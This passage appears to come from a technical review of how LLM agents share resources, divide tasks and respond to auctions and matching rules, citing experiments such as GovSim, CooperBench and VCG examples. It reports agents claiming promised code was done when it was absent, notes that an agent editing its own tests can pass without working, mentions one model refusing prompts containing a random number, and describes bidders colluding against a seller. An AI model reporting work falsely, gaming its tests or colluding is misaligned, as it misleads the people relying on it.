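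Mori and Johnson (George Washington University) tested how LLM agents share a limited resource in 43 runs with groups of three or four agents. In the prompt, they gave each agent the number of agents and the capacity, told it to maximise its own payoff, and usually assigned it a personality, such as cautious or optimistic. An agent scored +1 for requesting the resource when demand stayed within capacity, +1 for holding back when there was an overload, and −1 otherwise. With four agents and two units, the larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and the smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25 per cent.

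The coin toss is a hard standard to meet, though, because the payoff rule encourages agents to send requests. A request is rewarded if at most one of the three other agents sends one, while holding back is rewarded only if all three send one. These chances are equal when each agent sends a request with a probability of about 0.65. At that equilibrium, 57 per cent of rounds are overloaded. The smaller models therefore did about as well as one would expect of selfish players, and only the larger ones did worse. Model size may not explain that difference, since personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs. In groups of three large-model agents sharing one unit, overload ranged from 25 per cent when all had cautious personalities to 89 per cent when all had optimistic ones. However, some of the agents that rarely sent requests got nothing for 100 rounds.

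Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used much smaller models: versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each of the seven agents' models received the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits, with no indication that a resource was being shared, and predicted the next digit. Separate code, which was given the capacity, added up the model's probabilities for all digits within capacity and used the total to set the probability that the agent sent a request. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, a population that simply sent requests with probability C/N (capacity divided by the number of agents) caused the least overload. At capacities of four and above, diverse models combined with a simple learning rule caused less overload than that population, and almost none at five or six.

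Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps. That may be true of these populations, but the best performer under scarcity used no model output. The populations also differed in diversity, learning and grouping, not in the intelligence mentioned in the title. The experiment shows how forecasts can synchronise demand, but it provides little evidence about LLM agents that read a task and choose an action.

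Recent models can also leave capacity unused even when they know it exists. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and told each agent to finish its own job before a deadline. In each round an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A failed and then recovered, but the status report lagged by two rounds. In the final round of the main test, nine jobs remained, and A could process six and B two. Every agent saw a record showing that A had just completed a job.

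Nine agents each send one job to either server A, which can complete six jobs, or server B, which can complete two. Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs, while nine at A would complete only six. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each averaged 6.00 completed jobs, and GPT-6 Luna averaged 6.04, because nearly all their agents chose A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's agents favoured B and averaged 4.88. If each agent had independently chosen A with probability 0.74, the average would have been 7.40.

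Selfishness does not explain the crowding at A, because if eight agents choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. Ignorance of the competition doesn't seem to explain it either, since telling the Haiku and Luna agents that nine of them remained brought no overall improvement. Making the agents differ from each other did help some models. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. When the nine agents had different numbers, Sol and Gemini each completed 7.25 jobs. When all nine had the same number, Sol completed 5.12 and Gemini 5.50. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the agents were grouped, so this is strong evidence that the variety within a group produced the gain.

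Giving agents numbers did not help every model. Haiku agents all chose A whatever their number, and Opus refused to answer a third of the time when its prompt contained a number. Haiku did spread its requests under an explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A. It then completed 7.46 jobs, as did Sol, which was still short of eight because the count of agents with low numbers varied from group to group.

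More information can even lead the agents to choose the same server at the same time. In a version where A never failed, Ezaki and colleagues showed the Luna agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 went to A, which served six. The ten rejected agents switched to B, which served two, and the remaining eight went back to A. The agents finished sooner when they could not see these counts.

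### Stocks that can run out

Overfishing a lake reduces what agents can catch later, while overloading a server wastes only the current round. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double at the end of the month, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. A run lasts at most twelve months.

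If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x in total, the next month starts with 2(h − x). The stock does not shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so x can be at most h/2. A full lake therefore supports a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. GovSim also includes a pasture and a polluted river, which follow the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues wrote the prompt to avoid pushing the models towards greed or cooperation. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for the full year in 53.3 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 per cent. Most of the other models never did. Several ended with exactly 20 units per agent, which is what five agents get by dividing the entire stock in the first month. Discussion reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Adding a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3 per cent, even though the other four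 agents had had three months to establish a norm.

These figures describe models from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, but one of the remedies is still instructive. Piatti and colleagues found that models preserved the resource for longer when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, a warning that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The software calculates that amount, so the prompt gives the agents a safe limit as well as a moral consideration, and the limit may account for much of the improvement.

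Later experiments suggest that the rules around the agents also matter. In GovSim without communication, Yuan and colleagues got a total gain of 400 when they asked agents to derive their shares from public roles, but 207 when agents tried to predict each other. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own fishing laws, including penalties for large catches and even expulsion. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake could not feed everyone, self-government gave no advantage, and the agents voted down laws they had drafted that would have saved the group.

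A shared stock can collapse even when agents manage it well, because there may be no way to sustain it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore calculates what a single planner in charge of the resource could achieve, and measures the agents' overuse against that. Designers can use the same calculation to check whether a rule for sharing the stock could help, since no rule can if the stock would run out even under the planner.

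### Enforcing the rules in software, and the costs

A rule in the prompt was enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash at the dining table and for Haiku and Sol with the two servers. But telling Luna exactly which server to use for each number worked no better than a rule that left most of its agents free to choose. An agent with a different owner may also never receive the prompt, so it is safer to put the rule in the software that controls the resource. Designers can avoid some conflicts by dividing the work so that agents don't need to share. Where agents must share, every rule slows the work somewhat or leaves some capacity idle.

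**Locks with expiry.** A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a file or device, and the software rejects changes from everyone else. The software can also refuse any lock request that breaks the numerical order, so the proof against circular waits holds whatever the models do. Locks need an expiry time because agents crash. If an edit usually takes one minute and the lock expires after five, a crashed agent can hold up the others for five minutes. If the lock expires after 30 seconds, it will often expire while its holder is still working, and a second agent may start changing the same file. The software can prevent this damage by numbering each lock as it is issued and rejecting changes that carry an old number, but the slower agent then loses its work.

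**Turn-taking.** Rotation used the service fully in the three-agent example because every agent always had a request to send. If each agent has work for only 60 per cent of its turns, the service is idle 40 per cent of the time. A queue avoids this by giving turns only to agents that ask for them, but every request must then pass through one program, and everything stops if that program fails. Taking turns also slows agents down. GPT-5.2's philosophers ate 0.45 meals per step when acting simultaneously and 0.12 when acting in sequence, although part of the drop occurred because only one moved at a time. Turns also need a time limit because an agent may do nothing useful with its turn, as Claude's long waits show.

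**Quotas.** A software-enforced cap of 10 tons per agent would keep the GovSim lake full however much a newcomer tried to take, provided the estimate of regrowth was correct. If the fish multiplied by 1.8 each month instead of 2, a fixed total catch of 50 tons would reduce the stock from 100 tons to 90, then 72, then about 40, which would not fill the quota in the fourth month. A quota of half the current stock would be safer, because the lake would shrink by only 10 per cent a month, leaving time to correct the error. For capacity that renews every minute, such as a request limit, the main drawback is that shares can sit idle. If three agents each have a third of the limit and only one is busy, two thirds goes unused. Lending out unused shares recovers some of this, but an agent that resumes work may have to wait for its share. The quota should also apply to each principal, who could otherwise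 get a larger share by starting more agents. Equal shares don't account for urgency, which is one reason to allocate by price or reported value instead.

**Randomised retry.** After a rejection, each agent waits for a random time before it tries again, and the range of possible delays doubles with every further failure. Widening the range from two time slots to eight cuts the chance that two agents collide from one in two to one in eight, but the average delay rises from half a slot to three and a half. Larger groups need far more room. By a formula that Yuan and colleagues prove, N agents choosing independently from the same distribution over K slots all pick different ones with a probability of at most

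(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If eleven agents each pick one of 100 slots at random, the chance that they all pick different slots is only 57 per cent. Retrying suits tasks with time to spare, and in the two-server experiment a second round before the deadline eliminated the loss from crowding. The program that sends the requests should draw the random delay, because models differ so much in what they do with a random number. When the agents have different owners, the server also has to reject retries that come too early, because an agent that never waits would otherwise get in ahead of those that do.

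## Dividing tasks among agents

Dividing work well prevents many of the conflicts that locks and queues manage. A central planner can assign the tasks, agents can bid for them, or peers can discuss who does what. All three methods require messages and lose some information, so a designer should first ask whether one agent could do the whole job.

### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and their outputs were joined. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work and checks the results. In decentralised teams, all the agents exchanged messages until they agreed, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with messages between peers. The nine models came from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families, and every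 design had the same tools and task prompts. The table gives averages over the models, with each team's result as a percentage change from the single agent's.

| Task | Single agent's success (%) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | Centralised, +80.8 | Independent, +57 |
| Web research | 31.8 | Decentralised, +9.2 | Independent, −35 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | Decentralised, +5.6 | Independent, −11 |
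| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | Independent, +1.7 | Centralised, −19.2 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | Hybrid, −2.1 | Independent, −14.9 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | Hybrid, −39.1 | Independent, −70.0 |

Financial questions are easy to divide because one agent can read the news while a second searches company filings and a third studies operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because the steps depend on each other. A single agent that had to make a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. For the same task, a centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third agent's job moved the task forward.

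Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standardised units, and reaches zero at P = 0.17. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two software benchmarks, though with only 20 problems each. It is still only a rough guide, because decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office work even though the single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The coefficient of −0.236 also loses statistical significance when Kim and colleagues correct either for testing 19 coefficients or for having only six benchmarks.

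Teams also tend to use more computation, which can make them look better than they are. Kim and colleagues aimed for equal budgets, but they reported about three times as many successes per token for single agents as for centralised teams, at almost the same success rate, so the teams must have used more tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require several facts in sequence. With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents answered 41.8 per cent of questions correctly on average, while the best of five team designs, a debate, answered 38.8 per cent. With 10,000, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6 per cent for single agents and 42.3 per cent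 for the best teams.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team derives from C. The data processing inequality then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary of a document can't contain more about the answer than the document does. But the theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of C, and real models do not. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the context with random tokens, a team working in sequence overtook the single agent. The theorem also has no force when the agents hold different private information, as agents of different owners usually do, because then no single agent has C to begin with.

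A single agent can also take over specialist roles. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turned such roles into skills, which are sets of instructions that one agent selects as needed. The paper reports that the single agent performed about as well as a team while using far fewer tokens, until it had so many similar skills that it confused them.

Communication grows faster than team size. If each of n agents reads a message from every other agent, a round takes n(n − 1) readings, which is 6 for three agents and 30 for six. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that as teams grew, token use increased quadratically, while performance rose and then fell. Speed can still justify a team, since none of these comparisons counted finishing early as a benefit.

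### Central planners

A planner splits the goal, assigns the pieces and assembles the results. Because it sees every result, it can catch mistakes before they spread. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, centralised teams overlooked earlier information in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent teams. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These amplification figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, not how many tasks failed. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53 per cent.

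A planner did not raise average success either. Centralised teams succeeded on 46.3 per cent of tasks, decentralised teams on 47.7 per cent and single agents on 46.6 per cent. Centralised teams also took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. If a designer does use a planner, the strongest model may be more useful as a worker. In a small test on web research, teams with strong workers beat teams with a strong planner in all three model families.

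The planner limits how far the team can grow. If it needs 30 seconds to read each report and a worker takes five minutes per task, ten workers keep it fully busy and an eleventh only lengthens the queue. The planner is also a single point of failure, because no worker receives new tasks when it stalls and every worker can inherit its error when it misreads a requirement. Storing the assignments outside the model lets a replacement planner resume after a crash, but it does not correct a bad plan.

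Separate principals also have reason to object to a central planner. If Alice's planner assigns work to Bob's agent, Alice decides how Bob's money is spent, learns what his agent can do and could keep the easy jobs for her own agent. A neutral planner removes the favouritism but still depends on what each side tells it about costs and abilities. Bob may reasonably prefer a system in which his agent can refuse a task.

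### Announcement and bidding

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way to divide tasks among computers that solve a problem together, and demonstrates it on a network of sensors. An agent with a task to hand out acts as manager, and the agents that could do the task are potential contractors. These roles are not fixed, so a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the parts.

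| Step | What happens | Honesty assumed | Self-knowledge assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce | The manager describes the task and invites bids by a deadline | The manager does not hide difficulties | It knows what the task requires and when it is done |
| Bid | Interested agents state their terms | Bids reflect real costs and abilities | Bidders can predict their own costs and chances |
| Award | The manager picks a bid and informs the bidders | The manager applies the criteria it announced, and the winner still means to do the work | The winner knows what else it has taken on |
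| Report | The winner returns the result | The winner does not claim unfinished work | It can tell whether the result is right |

Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, describe the approach as cooperative problem solving, so they could assume that agents were honest. A selfish contractor might bid for every job and complete only the most profitable ones, and preventing this requires penalties for broken promises. Even a cooperative contractor may not know whether dropping one task for another would help the system as a whole.

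Whoever owns the agents, a manager can hire the wrong one if they honestly misjudge their own chances of success. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 credits to the manager. Agent A asks for 4 credits and has a 90 per cent chance of success, so hiring it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 credits on average. Agent B asks for 1 credit and estimates its chance at 70 per cent, so the manager hires it, expecting a value of 6. If B's real chance is 40 per cent, hiring it is worth only 3. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tests whether agents can price their own work. A later paper on auctions cites it for the finding that off-the-shelf models predict both their success and their token costs badly.

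A manager could ignore such claims and rely on each contractor's record, but it would first have to try several contractors to build those records. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers, one correct 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Before each choice, the prompt showed the agent how often it had used each peer and how well each had done. Over 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and keep using it.

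In this case, using the worse peer throughout loses only five correct answers out of 50 on average. Fifty questions are also too few to show reliably which peer is better, because with 25 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, more than the true gap of 10. But an agent that commits to one peer after a few rounds would miss a much larger gap just as easily if the better peer happened to start badly.

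Simple software can prevent this. The upper confidence bound rule scores each peer by its success rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, commonly √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the agent has used that peer. If, after ten rounds, peer A has succeeded in five of nine attempts and peer B has failed its only one, A scores 0.56 + 0.72 = 1.28 and B scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent tries B again. Choi and colleagues built a more elaborate version that also factors in how far a peer's answer differs from the agent's own. It improved results, whereas prompting models to balance exploring and exploiting often did worse than picking peers at random.

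### Auctioning each step of a workflow

Bidding can also decide which agent takes the next step of a longer job. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, let agents buy unfinished work, improve it and sell it on. An agent's profit is

resale price + final reward, if any − cost of its own work − purchase price.

Suppose a finished answer earns $1.00. An agent that can complete a draft for $0.10 values the draft at $0.90 and might bid $0.80. An earlier agent that can write the draft for $0.20 and sell it for $0.80 then values the raw task at $0.60. The final reward pays for the earlier steps, and no planner has to judge how much each agent contributed.

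The chain breaks if only one agent can finish the draft. That agent can bid one cent, which doesn't cover the writer's $0.20 cost, so the writer leaves the market. Gemp and colleagues saw this collapse in a simulated translation market with one agent per route. The market recovered when they added competitors with slightly different costs. Two of the four bidding methods still did poorly with two agents per route, but all four methods worked with four agents per route.

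In a market for answering questions from news and other sources, agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time. A single central agent using the same model succeeded 48.4 per cent of the time. One using the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.8 per cent but cost about ten times as much as the market. On a mathematics test, the auction scored 74.8 per cent, and a central router working from a prompt scored 72.6 per cent.

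These gains do not show that auctions beat planning. Gemp and colleagues trained small neural networks to place the bids, because language models are bad at judging their own chances of success, but the central agents had no comparable training. With a different training method, the news market reached only 40 per cent, less than the central agent with the same model. The market wasn't fully decentralised either, since a central model scored how relevant each agent was to the current state of the task. In another test, that scoring made the market cost about eight times as much as a central agent with the same model and practically the same accuracy. The method also handles only one step at a time, so agents can't work in parallel, which is what made teams useful for financial analysis.

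### Free discussion among peers

Agents can divide work by discussing it with each other, without a planner or an auctioneer. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks, each consisting of two features to add to the same code. Each agent saw only the description of its own feature and worked in its own copy of the code, but it could message its partner at any time. Software then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The two features in each task were compatible, though their reference solutions changed overlapping code in 77 per cent of the tasks.

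Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Across all five models, pairs did 30 per cent worse on average. Khatua and colleagues blame a lack of social intelligence, but the single agent also had the advantage of reading both descriptions and having nothing to merge. The experiment measures the total drop in success from splitting closely connected work between isolated agents, and a shared workspace might reduce that drop.

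The agents tried to coordinate, spending up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages, split about equally between plans, questions and progress updates. Messages reduced the number of clashing edits, but success did not differ significantly when Khatua and colleagues switched messaging off.

To find out why, the researchers read 50 failed runs. They attributed 26 per cent of the failures to poor communication, such as vague or repetitive messages and unanswered questions. Broken commitments accounted for 32 per cent. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it. The largest group, 42 per cent, involved wrong expectations. In one run, an agent was told exactly where its partner would insert code, then worked as if that code would not exist. These percentages depend on the researchers' reading of a small sample, so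 we can be more confident that all three causes occur than that they rank in this order.

On 46 easier tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If each agent adds its own feature, success would fall even if coordination got no harder, because every feature has to work. But if features failed independently and equally often, the two-agent rate would imply about 57 per cent success with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

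The agents occasionally divided a task well without prompting. Some agreed on who would build which part, some reserved particular files or line ranges, and some offered a partner two complete plans to choose between. Role division worked when both agents explicitly confirmed it, since a partner can easily miss a one-sided announcement. Because the agents rarely divided tasks well on their own, a designer should build the division into the protocol.

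### Rules for dividing work

The evidence for the four rules below is indirect, because none of these experiments compared teams that followed them with teams that didn't. The rules do address failures that occurred in the experiments, and they apply whether a planner, an auction or the agents themselves assign the tasks.

**Designers should split work where dependencies are few.** They can list what each task reads and writes, then give tasks that use the same resources to one agent. A long chain of dependent steps should usually stay with one agent. If six hours of a ten-hour job must run in sequence, four agents can cut the other four hours to one, so the job still takes seven hours, plus any time the agents spend communicating.

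**Interfaces should be settled before work starts.** An interface is what one piece of work may assume about another, such as a function's name, the values it accepts and the units it returns. In CooperBench, 29.4 per cent of pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had clashing edits, compared with 51.5 per cent of pairs that did not. The difference held in seven of eight difficulty groups, although early planning may be a sign of good coordination rather than its cause. Agents also need to agree on more than where each will edit. Two agents successfully divided the lines but still failed because they had never discussed which parameter values to use. Bădică and colleagues note that older multi-agent systems used formal languages to avoid the misunderstandings that ordinary language allows. A fixed format for interfaces, with a test that both sides must pass, recovers some of that precision.

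**Each artefact should have one owner.** An artefact is anything the work produces, such as a file or a section of a report. Only the owner may change it, and other agents ask the owner for changes. Ownership works like a lock that lasts for the whole job, so software can enforce it. However, other agents may have to wait, and the system needs a way to replace an owner that stalls. If two features need to change the same few lines, it is simpler to give both to one agent.

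**Agents should check each other's deliverables rather than rely on progress reports.** When one agent never added the check it had promised, its partner could not find out because it could not see that agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages and test the combined code before declaring it safe. The tests have to run on the combined code because a clean merge is little evidence that it works, as the pair with mismatched parameters showed. Someone other than the worker should write and control the tests, since an agent that can edit its own tests can pass them without doing the work. If the agents work for separate principals, the two sides need to agree on the tests and on who runs them before either starts.

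## Auctions and matching rules that reward honest reports

To divide a resource well, an allocator needs to know how much each agent would gain from a share, and it usually has to get this information from the agents. Suppose A and B each need 60 GPU-hours, and the allocator splits the 100 available hours in proportion to stated need. If both are honest, each gets 50. If A claims 90, it gets 60 and B gets 40. B can restore the even split by also claiming 90, but then the allocator can no longer learn real need from the reports. Equal quotas remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they ignore differences in need.

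Agents that care only about a shared total have no reason to exaggerate. Agents with different principals do, and so do agents with one owner if each pursues only its own task. A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others do. If v_i stands for agent i's true preferences, r_i for any other report, r_−i for the reports of everyone else and u_i for agent i's payoff, the condition is

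u_i(v_i, r_−i) ≥ u_i(r_i, r_−i) for every r_i and every r_−i.

Truthful reporting is then a dominant strategy in the weak sense that it never does worse than a lie, so an agent doesn't have to predict what the others will report.

### Second-price and VCG auctions

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose B values a GPU at 7 credits, and let m be the highest bid from anyone else.

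If m is below 7, a bid of 7 wins and earns B a profit of 7 − m. Any other winning bid earns the same profit, and a bid below m earns nothing. If m is above 7, a bid of 7 loses and B gets 0. B could win by bidding more than m, but it would then pay m, which is more than the GPU is worth to it. Bidding 7 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever m is, because B's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, B would earn nothing by bidding 7, so it should bid less. How much less depends on what B guesses its rivals will bid.

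The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to several items. Each agent reports a value for every bundle it might receive, and the allocator picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays for the loss it causes the others:

payment of i = (highest total value the others could get without i) − (value the others get in the chosen allocation).

Suppose there are two GPUs. A values the pair at 12 credits and a single GPU at 0. B values one GPU at 7, and C values one at 4. A wins both, because that gives a total value of 12, while giving one each to B and C would give 11. A pays 11, the value B and C lose because A takes part, and keeps a profit of 1. B and C pay nothing. Since C bids 4, B could win only by bidding more than 8, and it would then pay 12 − 4 = 8 for a GPU that is worth 7 to it.

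This works in general because agent i's payoff, its value minus its payment, equals the total value of the chosen allocation minus the total value the others could have had if agent i were absent. Agent i's report can't change the second total, and the allocator already maximises the first if the report is true.

However, VCG can bring in less than a losing bidder offered. If A valued the pair at 10 instead of 12, B and C would win. B would pay 10 − 4 = 6 and C would pay 10 − 7 = 3, so the seller would collect 9 credits after turning down A's bid of 10.

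### Matching without money

When some principals won't accept payments or have no common currency, deferred acceptance can match them without payments. In this method, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each proposer applies to its first choice. Each receiver with one place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. If an applicant it prefers arrives later, the receiver drops the one it was keeping. The process stops when there are no more rejections. The result is stable, meaning that no proposer and receiver would both prefer each other to the partners they have.

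Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for the proposing side. An agent loses nothing by applying to its favourite first, because if it is rejected, its second choice will still consider it on equal terms with earlier applicants. The Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final immediately. An agent rejected by a popular first choice may then find its second choice already full, so it can do better by listing a safer option first.

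The receiving side can gain by lying. Suppose agent 1 prefers server X and agent 2 prefers server Y, while X's owner prefers agent 2 and Y's owner prefers agent 1. If everyone is honest, both agents get their first choice. But if X's owner falsely declares agent 1 unacceptable, agent 1 applies to Y, whose owner drops agent 2. Agent 2 then applies to X, so X's owner gets the agent it prefers. Alvin Roth proved that no stable rule is strategyproof for both sides, so deferred acceptance suits cases where the receivers' rankings are fixed policies that nobody can manipulate.

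Deferred acceptance also relies on each agent caring only about its own assignment. Choosing one outcome for the whole group is harder, for example when agents with different owners must agree on one database for a joint project. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes are possible and agents may rank them in any order, a deterministic rule based on those rankings is strategyproof only if it always picks one particular agent's favourite. VCG avoids this limit because it uses payments and assumes that agents measure their gains in the same money. A designer who can neither charge agents nor restrict their possible preferences has to let one agent decide, use some randomness or accept that agents can sometimes gain by misreporting.

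*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five matching rules with free negotiation. Five proposing agents faced five receivers in scenarios about jobs, high schools and nurseries. The agents ran on either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2's reasoning switched off. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes strategic lying easier. The prompts explained each rule without naming it or mentioning a dominant strategy. Hoshino and colleagues used five sets of preferences and ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, scenario, model and preference set.

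Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86 per cent of trials in every combination. Negotiation between randomly paired agents never did so in more than 60 per cent. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, and in a few combinations they did as well as deferred acceptance, but their results varied widely. The table shows how often proposers submitted exactly their true rankings.

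| Rule | How it assigns places | Strategyproof for proposers | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Proposers choose in random order from what is left | Yes | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | As described above | Yes | Mostly near 100% |
| Top trading cycles | Proposers trade the priorities they hold | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, higher with GPT-5.2 |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Cancels some priorities to give proposers better places | No | 87% on average with two sets of preferences |
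| Boston mechanism | Makes each acceptance final at once | No | Lowest of the five |

Hoshino and colleagues took their instructions from an experiment with people, who were much less truthful than the agents. On two sets of preferences used in both experiments, about 55 per cent of people reported honestly under deferred acceptance, compared with 95 per cent of the agents. The agents often lied under the Boston mechanism and usually gained by it, so they weren't simply honest by habit. Contrary to the theory, Gemini agents lied more often under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the scenario was a labour market, although the rules were identical. Only proposers submitted rankings, so the experiment didn't test how agents would behave on the side where lying can help.

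### Proportional sharing by bid

VCG needs each agent's value for every bundle it might receive. The Kelly mechanism takes only one bid from each agent, divides capacity in proportion to the bids, and charges each agent what it bid. But it isn't strategyproof, and strategic bidding can give capacity to agents that value it less.

Suppose one unit of capacity is worth 2 credits to A and 1 credit to B, with fractions worth proportionally less. The best allocation gives everything to A, for a total value of 2. Agents that treated the price as fixed would reach it, because A would keep buying until the price rose to 2, and B would drop out once it passed 1. A strategic agent notices that a higher bid also raises the price of the capacity it already has. If A bids x and B bids y, A's payoff is

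2x / (x + y) − x.

This is highest when 2y = (x + y)². The same calculation for B gives x = (x + y)². Solving the two equations gives x = 4/9 and y = 2/9, so A gets two thirds of the capacity and B gets one third. The total value is 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3, about 17 per cent below the best possible. Yao, Chen and Zhang cite a 2004 proof by Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis that the loss at equilibrium never exceeds a quarter.

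Yao, Chen and Zhang also had Gemini Pro agents play this game. When the prompt instructed each agent to maximise its profit in the current round only, repeated play led to the equilibrium. A second prompt covered ten rounds and explained that everyone would save money if all bids fell by the same factor. It also advised agents to signal with low bids and punish rivals that exploited them. With this prompt, the agents lowered their bids. In one pair, each agent would bid 0.5 credits and earn 0.5 at equilibrium, and one agent calculated that both would earn 0.9 if they bid 0.1.

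Yao, Chen and Zhang describe this as a cooperative outcome that maximises social welfare, but their measure leaves out the seller. Both agents in that pair valued capacity equally, so every split had the same total value, and the agents' gain came entirely from the seller. The bidders had in effect learned to collude from the prompt. When agents could see only the sum of all bids, they did not reach this outcome, even though the sum is enough to work out each agent's payoff. A seller worried about coordinated low bids might therefore publish only the total.

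### The same rule in easier steps

A strategyproof rule helps only if agents report truthfully under it, and how a designer presents the rule can make that easier or harder. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested two versions of the second-price auction. In both, three agents with private values between $0 and $49 competed for one item, and the prompt defined earnings as value minus price. In the sealed version, each agent submitted a bid. In the clock version, the price rose in 50-cent steps, and each agent chose at every step whether to stay or leave. The last agent remaining won and paid the price at which the previous one had dropped out. The table gives the average difference between bids, or exit prices, and true values.

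| Model | Sealed bid ($) | Ascending clock ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The clock makes it easier to see that the truthful strategy is safe. Suppose the price is $20 and the item is worth $30 to an agent. If the agent leaves now, it gets nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at $30, it still gets nothing at worst, so it can see that staying is safe without considering its rivals. The economist Shengwu Li calls a mechanism obviously strategyproof if, at every step, the worst outcome of staying truthful is at least as good as the best outcome of departing from the truthful strategy. The sealed auction does not meet this definition, because a truthful bid may win nothing while some other bid may win the item at a low price. An agent therefore has to compare its possible bids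 for each set of rival bids.

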